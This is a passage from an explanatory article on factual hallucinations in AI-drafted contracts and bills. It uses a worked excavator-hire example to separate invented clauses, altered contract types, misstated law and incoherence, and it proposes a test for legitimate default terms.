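# Factual hallucinations in AI-drafted contracts and statutes

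## How language models are used to draft contracts and statutes

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write first drafts of contracts, single clauses and bills. Some of these drafts read well but are wrong. A draft may include a term that nobody agreed to, provide for the sale of a machine that its owner meant to rent out, or rely on a statute that does not exist. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, which roughly means text that looks sound but departs from the law or from what the drafter had to record.

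### Drafts and operative text

In everyday speech, "contract" means both a deal and the document that records it. Mik (2026) distinguishes the two in *Contractual Deepfakes*, a legal analysis of whether models can generate contracts. The agreement creates the rights and duties, and the document is evidence of that agreement. Most contracts don't need a document. A contractual document can also exist without an agreement, as with a blank standard form or the last version of a deal that collapsed. Similarly, a contract draft has no agreement behind it until the parties adopt it.

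Similarly, a statutory draft, which is a bill or an amendment to one, changes nobody's legal position until the legislature passes it and any further required step, such as a president's signature or royal assent, is complete.

Operative text is the wording that creates, changes or ends rights and duties once the parties sign or the legislature enacts it. "The Hirer shall pay £2,000 on the first day of each month" is operative, but a covering email or the summary a sponsor attaches to a bill is not. Drafters write operative text from instructions, which include the names of the parties, the terms of the deal or the aim of the policy, and any template or source text the client provides.

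Someone who asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give can check the answer or ignore it. If they ask for a tenancy agreement instead, two people may sign it and be bound by the notice period it contains. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of clause drafting, describes such output as "potential operative legal language". Under English law, as Mik explains, people who sign a document are generally bound by it whether or not they read it, and whether a lawyer or a model wrote it. An enacted bill also binds people who never saw a draft and could not have declined it. A programmer can run generated code before relying on it, but a contract cannot be tried out first, and it may get its first real test in a dispute years after signature.

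### What the parts of a draft do

Suppose a builder wants to hire an excavator from a plant company for six months at £2,000 a month. The draft contract will consist of numbered clauses, each dealing with one matter. Definitions, usually near the front, fix the meaning of the capitalised words. If "Equipment" means the excavator and its attachments, every clause about the Equipment also covers the attachments, and changing one line of the definition changes all of those clauses.

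A governing law clause specifies the legal system, such as English or New York law, that a court will use to interpret the document and fill its gaps. A liability cap sets the most that one side can recover from the other. It may be a single sentence and be worth more than the whole contract price. Clauses that limit liability are among the most heavily negotiated in commercial contracts, according to Mik, and English courts expect clearer language when a party gives up a more valuable right.

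Statutes have comparable parts, such as definitions, duties and powers, exceptions, penalties, and a commencement date. Widening a definition or dropping an exception changes who has to obey the statute.

Much of the law that applies to a contract does not appear in it. Statutes can add terms to a contract, require particular terms or invalidate terms. In the United Kingdom, legislation from 1996 prescribes many of the payment provisions in construction contracts, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires terms in consumer contracts to be fair. A drafter therefore has to know which rules outside its text apply to a contract, and these depend heavily on the type of contract.

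### One bargain, several kinds of contract

The builder's six payments of £2,000 over half a year could be made under either a hire or a sale by instalments. The plant company remains the owner under a hire and gets the excavator back, whereas under a sale the builder ends up owning it and can sell it on. The two arrangements can also differ in who bears the loss if the excavator burns and whether the builder's creditors can claim it if the business fails.

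Other agreements also fall into types that carry different rights. A lease gives the tenant an interest in the land, often with statutory protection against eviction, while a licence gives only permission to be there. A person who works for a business may be an employee, with paid holiday and rights on dismissal, or an independent contractor, typically with neither.

A contract's terms determine its type, whatever its title. In *Street v Mountford* (1985), the House of Lords treated a document headed as a licence as a tenancy because its terms gave the occupier exclusive possession for a period at a rent. Mik points to a later dispute over ship's fuel, *PST Energy 7 Shipping v OW Bunker* (2016). The supplier gave the shipowner time to pay and kept title to the fuel until payment, but allowed the ship to burn it before then. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not a contract of sale within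 the Sale of Goods Act 1979, although most people would call it a sale. A drafter who changes the terms can therefore change the contract's type without changing its title, and perhaps without noticing.

### How a model turns instructions into a draft

A user types the instructions and may attach other material, such as a list of agreed terms or an earlier contract. The model then generates the document piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a fragment of one), given all the words so far:

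P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The software picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. If the draft so far reads "The governing law of this Agreement is the law of", the software may continue with the place given in the instructions, a blank in square brackets, or a place that is common in similar documents.

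These probabilities come from two sources. One is parametric knowledge, which is what the model has stored in its weights, the numerical settings that training produced. In Mik's example, if the phrase "contracts are enforceable agreements" occurs often in the training text, the weights make that sequence of words more probable. The model cannot look up the text of a statute in its weights, and they contain no information from after training ended.

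The other source is the text the model receives at the time of use. This includes the instructions and often passages found through retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a collection, such as current legislation or a firm's past contracts, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, credits retrieval and extra training on legal material with making drafts more accurate, consistent and compliant. Mik doubts that retrieval helps much, because the model must still select the retrieved provision that suits the deal.

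She also concludes, more broadly, that word prediction cannot be relied on to produce a contract fitted to a particular transaction. Her account of the mechanism is right, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Predicting the next word of a long agreement well may require working out a lot about the transaction, and only tests can show how much of this a given model does. Her description of a single pass from left to right, with no chance to go back, also fits fewer systems than it once did. Agentic tools, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, can research the rules, write a draft, look for problems and revise. In the survey behind the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 15% of respondents said their organisations already used agentic tools of some kind.

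### Filling in a template

The older way to automate drafting is to fill in a template, which involves no prediction. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) traces this method back to the 1980s. A lawyer writes the document once, marking slots for details such as a name or a salary and adding conditions such as "include this section only if the employee gets seminar days". Software puts the user's answers into the slots, and every other word stays as the lawyer wrote it. One American service, LawHelp Interactive, delivers more than a million free sets of documents a year this way.

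Lawyers and legislators also draft from existing text. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes that contracts often begin from a standard form and then move away from it as the parties negotiate. News From The States reports that lawmakers have long taken bill language from other states, or from proposals that industry and interest groups pitched to them.

A template can be a poor fit for the deal, but Mik argues that it is easier to review than a generated contract. The reader knows where the template's text came from and can concentrate on the changes, whereas they have to check a generated contract line by line.

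Lauritsen and Westermann gave both kinds of work to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. One task supplied an employment agreement as a template with five slots. The model generally put the information in the right places, but only one of the five finished agreements complied with the instructions. The model asked users about matters that were not slots, such as the start date, and frequently altered wording that the template was supposed to lock. The score is weak evidence about current systems, because the test used only five examples per task and a model that is now old. Still, the altered wording shows a difference in kind from conventional template software, which cannot rewrite the fixed text at all.

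Another task supplied only a list of things that a sale contract should contain. The model added an opening formula and a place for signatures, neither of which was on the list. In the published example, the seller's note gives 20 December 2024 as the day the buyer will collect the car. The finished contract also uses 20 December as the date of the agreement and the date of the sale, though nobody had supplied either date. The authors still scored every document in the experiment as free of hallucinations because they counted only entirely new facts.

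### Who drafts with these tools

AI use is now common among lawyers, though survey estimates vary. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% figure on more than 700 respondents. Both surveys count AI use for any purpose, and the most common purpose in Texas was legal research.

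The best available figure on drafting comes from a Thomson Reuters Institute survey, in which 49% of legal professionals who already used generative AI used it to draft contracts. The survey ran in October and November 2025 and reached 1,514 people in law, tax, risk and government across 27 countries. Thomson Reuters sells software to these professions, drew the sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI. The share among all lawyers must be lower, if only because many do not use generative AI at all.

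*A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter on legislative technology, cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which AI use among American legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. Worldwide, 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary data in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments*. Neither figure separates bill drafting from other uses, such as transcription, research or correspondence.

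The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that congressional staff use chatbots to draft amendments, under House guidance that forbids using AI to finalise legislation. Companies also sell AI drafting tools. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes one from Vulcan Technologies that generates proposed statutory or regulatory text with supporting citations. McQue found no regulation that requires a human to draft legislative text.

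### Three things to check a draft against

Whoever receives a draft can check it against the instructions, against the law, and for internal consistency. Any careful reader can check for consistency using only the document. For example, clause 9 of an excavator hire agreement might refer to a Schedule 3 that does not exist, or the hire charge might be monthly on one page and quarterly on another.

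If a draft adds a liability cap of £10,000, the sentence may be flawless, and only someone who knows that the parties never discussed a cap can tell that it was invented. Comparing the draft with the instructions also reveals omissions, such as the builder's negotiated right to return the machine early. For a bill, the instructions are the sponsor's policy aim, which is often less precise than a set of deal terms and so harder to check against.

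Comparing a draft with the law requires the current rules of the right jurisdiction. The comparison shows whether an Act cited in the draft exists and whether a consumer contract contains a term that consumer law forbids. A bill must fit the constitution and the statutes already in force. Mik calls a contract "viable" if it suits the transaction and complies with the law, which amounts to passing two of these comparisons.

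A draft can be tested for internal consistency, lawfulness and fidelity to the client's instructions, and it can pass any two of these tests but fail the third. An agreement to sell an excavator by instalments may be consistent and lawful but still wrong for a builder who asked to hire one. Instructions rarely cover everything. If the builder mentioned neither insurance nor repairs, a competent drafter would raise both, so a term is not an error merely because the instructions omit it.

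## What counts as a hallucination in a draft, and how it differs from incoherence

Suppose the builder now wants the excavator for longer. The plant company asks a model for a contract and gives it these instructions: hire out the machine for 24 months at £2,000 a month, require the builder to return it at the end, and apply English law. The instructions also record that the parties have not agreed any cap on liability. The draft that comes back contains five mistakes:

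- Ownership of the excavator passes to the builder on the last payment.
- Neither side's liability can exceed £100,000.
- The plant company must give 14 days' notice before collecting the machine, "under section 4 of the Equipment Hire Act 2011", a title made up for this example.
- "The Owner shall pay the Owner £2,000 on the first day of each month."
- The hire lasts 24 months in clause 2 and 36 months in clause 14.

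Although a lawyer would want all five corrected, researchers would disagree about which are hallucinations. This is partly why published hallucination rates often measure different things.

### Competing definitions

In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justifies borrowing the word by arguing that hallucinated text also seems real and is hard to spot at first glance. It defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition later work often repeats.

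That definition suited programs that turned one text into another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the meaning has changed since in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. The word first covered machine translations unrelated to the original sentence, and then any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models grew more capable, researchers extended it to false statements about the world. The two senses can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call this a hallucination, but those who study general question answering might not.

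Work on summaries and similar tasks distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source is the plant company's instructions, the ownership clause is intrinsic because the builder is supposed to return the machine. The liability cap is also intrinsic because the instructions record that nobody agreed one. If the instructions hadn't mentioned liability, the cap would be extrinsic. Some recent papers also use "extrinsic" in another sense. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses it for information that has no basis in the model's training data, regardless of what the client supplied.

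Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into two kinds, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no support in them, like the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the material supplied with them, or the rest of the model's own answer. The invented Act is a factuality hallucination, and the ownership clause and the cap are faithfulness hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that some researchers would reserve "hallucination" for unfaithfulness. They treat factuality as a separate matter because checking it requires an outside authority.

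*The Map of Misbelief* objects that Huang's kind of split conflates the source of an error with the test it fails. If the supplied text gives 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful to the text. Liu and colleagues also consider the source of an error. They exclude cases where a model has the facts right but ignores its goal, so they might not count the ownership clause as a hallucination if the model had registered the request for a hire but drafted a sale anyway. These distinctions help people who build and repair models, but a person reviewing a draft cannot see where the ownership clause came from and can only compare it with the instructions.

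*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of legal hallucination, in which a model's answer conflicts with the prompt, with the training corpus (the text the model learned from) or with the facts of the world. The paper mentions drafting among the tasks where conflict with the prompt causes trouble, and it classes misstatements of the law as conflict with the world. The error rates it reports, from 58% to 88% for models that are now old, count only conflict with the world. Conflict with the training corpus matters to a law firm that trains a model on its own memos and wants the output to reflect them. It is a poor test for a contract, because a clause may resemble nothing in the training data and still be exactly what the client asked for.

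Dahl and colleagues also point out that a model cannot always avoid every kind of conflict. If the plant company's instructions had asked for compliance with the "Equipment Hire Act 2011", the draft would have had to either misstate the law or depart from the instructions. They suggest that a model that puts the facts first may be better for people without lawyers, while sophisticated lawyers might be better served by one that puts their instructions first. When drafting, a model can also leave the Act out and tell the client why.

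*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer test for legal research tools, because these tools cite sources for their answers. The test covers whether an answer is correct and whether it is grounded, meaning that valid legal sources support it. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or if it relies on a source that does not support it. One example answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The same answer with no citation would count as incomplete rather than as a hallucination.

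Companies that sell such tools have used narrower definitions. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for fabricated cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Suppose the excavator draft had cited the Sale of Goods Act 1979 for its notice duty. The Act exists but contains no such duty. Magesh's definition would count this as a hallucination but the narrow one would not, even though the error would be harder to spot than a made-up Act. However, groundedness can be tested only in text that relies on a source, and most contract clauses cite nothing.

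### Whether incoherent text counts

A clause such as "The Owner shall pay the Owner" is a hallucination under any definition that includes nonsensical text. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that wrote the next paragraph of American court documents, uses such a definition. It covers text that is incoherent, unfaithful, inaccurate or irrelevant. The study also generally counts needless repetition, informal style and citations that break the format of the Bluebook, an American citation guide.

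Their automated detector found hallucinations in around 80% of the paragraphs, but that figure does not measure how many misdescribed a case. In the 20 paragraphs labelled by hand to test the detector, 45% of the labels were for conflict with the cited sources and 18% were for the group that includes repetition and style. Misused sources were therefore probably the larger problem, though 20 paragraphs is a very small sample.

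Huang and colleagues classify internal contradictions as "logical inconsistency", a type of faithfulness hallucination. Their example is a solution to an equation that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. Similarly, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies as intrinsic hallucination a summary that gives a person's birth year first as 1980 and later as 1975.

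There is a good argument for counting contradictions as hallucinations. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes a medical note that records both no family history of bowel problems and a father with colon cancer. One of these statements must be false, even if nobody knows which. But a contract can be incoherent in other ways, such as by referring to a missing schedule, and still record every agreed term correctly.

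Incoherent text and plausible errors also carry different risks. Van Deemter (2024) observes in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that readers are more likely to take a falsehood seriously if it is well written. No one would budget for a payment from the plant company to itself, but the builder might well rely on the £100,000 cap when deciding how much insurance to buy.

A single hallucination rate also doesn't show which errors a model tends to make. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) compared four models on 510 contracts. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate (50.9%) when the measure covered only wrong content in clauses the models had detected, but the highest (65.5%) when it also covered fabrications. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* warns more generally that results differ across hallucination benchmarks partly because the benchmarks define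 hallucination differently.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* distinguishes hallucination from incoherence. Its rubric scores each generated clause on nine dimensions, including separate scores for architectural coherence, legal soundness and scenario alignment. Separate scoring is better for assessing drafts. Under this approach, a factual hallucination is text that seems sound but departs from the instructions, the source documents or the law in force, while incoherence is a flaw within the text itself.

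### Sorting the five mistakes

On these definitions, the mistakes in the excavator draft fall out as follows.

| Mistake | Kind of error | What a reader needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership passes on the last payment | Altered contract type: a sale by instalments in place of a hire | The instructions |
| £100,000 cap on liability | Invented clause | The instructions |
| Notice duty under the "Equipment Hire Act 2011" | Misstated law | A search of current legislation |
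| The Owner pays the Owner | Incoherence | The draft alone |
| 24 months in one clause, 36 in another | Incoherence and a departure from the instructions | The draft alone to see the conflict, and the instructions to see which figure is wrong |

If the document is still titled "Hire Agreement", the title may be a clue that the ownership clause is wrong. But contracts that combine hire with eventual ownership are common, so the title doesn't prove it. The notice clause misstates the law and also imposes a duty to give 14 days' notice, which the parties didn't ask for and the law doesn't require. A reviewer who can't find the cited Act and deletes the citation corrects the first error but leaves the duty in place.

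The excavator contract can combine coherence and faithfulness in four ways.

| | Faithful to the instructions | Unfaithful to the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | The builder hires the excavator for 24 months at £2,000 a month and returns it at the end | Ownership passes to the builder on the last payment |
| **Incoherent** | Every agreed term is right, but one clause refers to a Schedule 3 that does not exist | One clause gives the hire period as 24 months and another as 36 |

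The clause in which the Owner pays the Owner is harder to classify. Read literally, it requires no payment from the builder. Most readers will assume the first "Owner" should be "Hirer", because people hire out machines to be paid, and on that reading the clause is faithful apart from one wrong word. The table also doesn't show whether the draft is correct about the law. A reference to a non-existent Act may be faithful to the client's instructions and still be false.

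The two hire periods fail both tests. A reader can see from the draft alone that clauses 2 and 14 conflict, but needs the instructions to know that 36 months is the wrong figure. Without them, the reader could not rule out that both figures are wrong. The extra year would cost the builder £24,000.

Many contracts contain a clause that ranks their parts in case of inconsistency. If the ranking favours clause 14, the contract appears to settle the conflict, but with a term nobody agreed to. A tool that checks drafts for consistency could do the same damage by changing 24 to 36 in clause 2, because that would remove the contradiction, which was the only sign of an error in the draft.

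Contradictions also make it hard to judge whether a draft is faithful. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything, so a draft that sets the hire period at both 24 and 36 months implies the instructions and every other possible deal. Van Deemter puts self-contradictory text in a separate class. A reader should use the instructions to resolve any contradictions before judging the rest of the draft.

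The contradiction may come from the client. If the plant company's email gives 24 months and the attached list of terms gives 36, a draft that copies both figures is faithful to the client's documents but incoherent. The drafter should have asked which figure was right.

### Can a clause be false?

Most of these definitions were written for text that describes something, but a clause such as "The Hirer shall pay £2,000 each month" imposes a duty. If the Hirer never pays, that breaks the contract but does not make the clause false. It may therefore seem odd to call any clause a factual error.

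A waiter's order slip has the same feature. It is an instruction to the kitchen, so it is not false if the kitchen burns the fish. But if the diner asked for trout and the waiter wrote down steak, the slip is wrong as a record of the order.

A draft contract also both sets out what the parties must do and records what they agreed. Mik distinguishes an agreement from its document, and on that distinction a clause can be false if it misstates the agreement. Before signature, presenting a clause as part of the deal means claiming that the parties agreed to it or that the client asked for it. That claim is false for the £100,000 cap. Once the contract is signed, a clause that misstated the agreement can become binding.

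Clauses can also be wrong about the law, because including a clause normally implies that the law will give it effect, which the law may not do. Some parts of a contract are plain statements of fact, such as background paragraphs, dates and references to legislation. A reference to "Section 4 of the Equipment Hire Act 2011" is false in the ordinary sense.

A provision in a bill can likewise misstate what the sponsor wants or be based on a false assumption about existing law. For example, an amendment that replaces section 12(3) of an Act is wrong if section 12 has only two subsections.

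Software researchers already apply the word "hallucination" to output that specifies things. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) concerns class diagrams, which set out the parts of a program and how they relate. A diagram can obey the rules of the notation but fail to suit its subject, for example by including an invented hierarchy of classes. Similarly, a contract clause can be well drafted but belong to a different deal.

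Liu and colleagues provide a formal definition that can accommodate contracts. An output y, produced in response to an input x, contains a hallucination if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

C(y) is the set of claims a reader can observe in the output y. The function T labels each claim true, false or unknown, using a "reference world", which defines what counts as true for the task, and a "conflict policy", which determines which source prevails when two disagree.

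For the excavator hire, the reference world would contain the instructions, any attached documents and the English law in force. A sensible conflict policy would put mandatory law first, then the instructions, then any template. C(y) would have to include claims that the draft only implies, such as "the parties agreed a cap of £100,000". Liu and colleagues leave the choice of claims to whoever designs the test, so their definition allows this, but including implied claims is a decision they did not make.

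The definition helps least with terms that the instructions do not address, which make up most of a typical contract. T marks the claims behind these terms as unknown, and Liu and colleagues warn against automatically treating unknown claims as hallucinations.

### Terms that nobody mentioned

The plant company's instructions fit into a few lines, but a usable contract might run to several pages. Van Deemter's analysis shows why this is awkward for any simple definition of faithfulness. He classifies a text by whether it follows logically from the input and whether the input follows from it. Suppose a database entry describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap:

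- "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, because it omits the price.
- "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong, because it adds a detail.
- "A vegetarian restaurant" is logically independent of the entry.
- "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts it.

By this standard, almost every competent contract is too strong, because a drafter has to supply much more than the information in the input. Van Deemter limits the full scheme to tasks where the text should express all of that information. He also leaves open whether an added detail counts as a hallucination if a reader could have inferred it with high probability.

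Under one possible test, an unmentioned contract term is legitimate if similar parties would very likely have agreed to it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide evidence for this test in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid a negotiated term in real signed contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the contract and a scenario that would trigger the term. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%.

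Models can evidently infer a lot about a missing term from the rest of the contract. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract, accuracy fell, and when they rewrote contracts to support the opposite answer, the predictions changed. They attribute about a third of the models' success to the specific language of the contract and the rest to general expectations about deals.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A drafter who always added the most likely term would therefore be wrong most often when the client had bargained for something special. In the experiment, a term was also always missing, whereas nothing is missing from the excavator deal. The parties did not agree to a cap, so even a perfect prediction of the usual cap would be wrong. Arbel and Hoffman are mainly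 concerned with courts, which fill gaps once the parties are in dispute, while a drafter can still ask the client.

A better test is whether anything beyond the model's habits supports the term. A term that the instructions do not mention is a legitimate default if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The law requires the term, or would supply it if the contract did not.
2. A document that the client provided as a basis for the draft contains it.
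3. An agreed term cannot work without it.

Any other term that affects money, risk, ownership, time or remedies needs the client's decision. The drafter may propose it, in square brackets or with a note, but a draft that presents it as settled contains an invented clause.

To apply the first condition, a reader can strike out the clause and check what the law would provide without it. UK legislation generally entitles a business to interest when another business pays late, at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. A clause that gives the plant company this rate changes very little, while one that sets the rate at 2 points above base reduces what the company can claim, though both would look ordinary in the draft.

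The third condition covers some of the arrangements for returning the machine. The draft has to address where the builder will return the excavator or have it collected, because the return can't happen without a place. But the return can work whether the builder or the plant company pays for transport, so the draft should leave that choice to the client.

The cap meets none of the three conditions. English law does not set a general cap for hire contracts, the plant company supplied no template, and the hire works without a cap. Because caps are common, a drafter could reasonably suggest that the parties consider one, but nothing supports the figure of £100,000.

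Standard wording near the end of a contract needs checking too. An entire agreement clause, for example, provides that the document contains the whole deal. If the plant company had promised by email to service the excavator every three months, this clause could prevent the builder from enforcing that promise.

The test allows routine clauses when the instructions give the drafter some freedom. "Use our usual terms" brings in the plant company's standard form. "A standard hire agreement" permits ordinary terms, though people may disagree about which terms are ordinary. Without this freedom the test would be too strict, because lawyers routinely add clauses on notices or insurance without asking about each one, and a draft with forty questions in square brackets would be of little use.

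The drafter can also consider how serious an error would be. Reiter notes that falsely recording that a patient was vomiting is a serious error, while falsely recording that the patient's wife was vomiting is a lesser one. Similarly, a drafter might choose a sensible method for sending notices without asking, but should ask before limiting liability.

Some cases will remain disputed. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, argues that when a legal task has several correct answers, it may be impossible to tell whether a text is a hallucination. She adds that less competent users will detect fewer hallucinations. Hou and colleagues found that a model's legal analysis could differ from the original lawyer's or judge's and still be acceptable, so a mismatch is weak evidence of error. The test for default terms doesn't remove these difficulties, but it gives reviewers who disagree about a clause something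 specific to look for.

The test for a bill starts from the sponsor's policy aim. A UK Act that does not specify a commencement date comes into force on the day of royal assent, so a clause naming that day adds nothing. A two-year delay would need the sponsor's approval, as would a £5,000 fine in a bill whose sponsor asked only for a new duty.

### Omissions and poor drafting

An omission leaves no text to mark as true or false, and Van Deemter notes that the standard account of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations does not discuss omissions. Yet an omission can change a contract's effect, because the law does not fill every gap. English law would generally require the builder to return the excavator even if the draft omitted that duty, but it would not normally supply a right to end the hire early that the builder had negotiated and the draft left out.

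Some omissions also make the remaining text false. Suppose the parties agreed that the builder would pay for repairs except those due to fair wear and tear, and the draft leaves out the exception. The remaining clause, "The Hirer shall pay for all repairs", imposes a duty that nobody agreed to, so the error is both an omission and a factual hallucination.

Other omissions are visible only to a specialist. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* gives the example of a privacy clause that fails to distinguish a controller's duties from a processor's. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clause may read well to anyone who doesn't know that the law treats the two differently.

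Readers can also draw false conclusions from what a text leaves out. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that does not mention an approaching hurricane. Similarly, a builder reading a contract with detailed clauses on charges but none on transport may assume that delivery is free. Reiter would call a statement a hallucination if it leads a reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. This definition is too broad for contracts, because a faithful clause can easily mislead someone who does not know the law, although such a clause still needs redrafting.

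Poor drafting is a separate problem. A clause may record the deal correctly and comply with the law but run to 200 words without a full stop, or repeat an earlier clause. These faults make a contract harder to use. Counting them as hallucinations, as Hou and colleagues do with repetition, would make it harder to tell how often a model gets the deal wrong.

Vague wording may or may not count as a hallucination, depending on the instructions. The plant company asked for the excavator back at the end of the 24 months, so "The Hirer shall return the Equipment within a reasonable time" departs from its instructions. If the company had not specified a return date, the same sentence would be merely vague.

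## Why models add terms, change the contract type and misstate the law

Mik makes the most detailed theoretical case that models will get contracts wrong. A sale agreement with clauses meant for a lease is not a "viable contract" by her standard because it does not suit the transaction. An English contract also fails if it breaks the rule against penalties, which limits what a party can be made to pay for breaching a contract. Terms that work between two companies may be wrong when one side is a consumer.

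Viability requires more than enforceability. Mik accepts that models can produce generic contracts that a court would enforce, but these may not suit the parties' deal.

Mik's standard is hard to apply before anyone signs. She treats approval by the parties' lawyers as some evidence that a contract is viable. She does not compare models' drafts with lawyers' drafts, because lawyers vary and people disagree about what makes one contract better than another. She therefore measures models against an ideal that a junior lawyer's first draft might also fail to meet.

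### How common wording produces each error

Mik's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training makes frequent word sequences more probable.
2. When the model drafts a contract, it favours those sequences.
3. Whether a clause suits a deal depends on the deal, however often the clause appears elsewhere.
4. Common but unsuitable wording will therefore tend to displace rarer wording that the deal needs.

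The second step needs qualifying because the instructions also affect the probabilities, so a model is more likely to use wording that is common in documents like the one it is writing. Mik herself notes that models can use the surrounding words to determine whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. Common wording should therefore cause the most errors where the instructions don't cover a point or where two kinds of document look alike.

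Models invent clauses when the instructions leave a subject out. Commercial contracts often cap liability, so a model is likely to write a cap if the instructions don't mention liability. The excavator instructions did record that nobody had agreed a cap, so the common wording could have produced one there only by overriding an instruction. Later experiments test directly whether common wording does this.

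Arbel and Hoffman found some evidence that models tend towards the usual term. In a larger version of their experiment, six models tried to predict a hidden clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts. They succeeded 98% of the time for promissory notes, which are highly standardised, but only 61% of the time for indemnification provisions, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. All six models failed on five of the contracts. With a model's help, the researchers classified the hidden clause in each of these five as reversing a usual rule, though they treat this classification as suggestive. One licence let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

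Standard wording only partly explains the models' answers. They scored 60% on unusual terms, where a program that only recited standard wording would have scored close to zero. Lawyers also tended to fall back on familiar terms. In a dispute over surplus bottles, most of the lawyers who answered wrongly chose the familiar rule that a buyer pays only for signed purchase orders, but the contract also required the buyer to pay for bottles produced in reliance on the buyer's forecasts.

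Mik illustrates the change of contract type with the sale of a Tesla car. She argues that a model will draw on any common text containing "sale", "car" and "Tesla", some of which may concern Tesla shares or come from marketing material. The example is weak because the word "car" already makes share terms unlikely, just as "river" makes the financial meaning of "bank" unlikely.

Her mechanism is more plausible for contracts that closely resemble each other. A contract to hire an excavator and a contract to buy one by instalments can both contain monthly payments, a duty to insure the machine and a right to take it back after missed payments. The main difference may be a single clause about what happens after the last payment. If the model takes that clause from the wrong kind of contract, it may write later clauses about ownership to match.

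A model can misstate the law because its training text predates a change in the law. In *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre v New Garage*, reported in 1915 and formerly the leading English case on penalties, the test was whether the sum payable for a breach was a genuine pre-estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court restated the test in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). A clause now fails only if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed.

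Mik expects models to favour *Dunlop* because lawyers have discussed it for a century. She contrasts more than 110 years of clauses based on that case with 13 years based on *Makdessi*. The 13 years must run from the Court of Appeal's decision in 2013, which the Supreme Court reversed, so less text is based on the current rule than she suggests.

The harm here would be modest. Suppose the plant company wants a daily charge for late return. The hire is worth about £66 a day, and a drafter following *Dunlop* might stay close to that figure. Under *Makdessi*, the company might justify a higher charge to protect its reputation for having machines ready on time. The lower charge would still be valid but would give the company less than the law allows. A model that missed a new statute banning a term could do more harm, because the term might have no effect.

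A case's frequency in the training data is also a crude guide to what a model learns about it. Articles on *Makdessi* usually explain that it changed the *Dunlop* test, so a model could learn the current rule from relatively few of them. Contract clauses rarely cite the cases behind them, and they can keep old wording for years. A model might therefore explain *Makdessi* correctly when asked about penalties but still write "genuine pre-estimate of loss" into a draft.

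Foreign law can enter a draft in the same way. Mik points out that consumer terms common in the United States, such as arbitration clauses, may be unacceptable in the European Union. The US Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), whereas an EU directive lists clauses that force consumers into arbitration among those that may be unfair. Mik goes too far in saying that models do not distinguish between the laws of Scotland and Australia, because naming Scots law in the instructions changes which words the model is likely to produce. The risk of importing foreign law is greater if the client never names a country, or if most examples of that type of contract come from another country.

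### Why training rewards a guess

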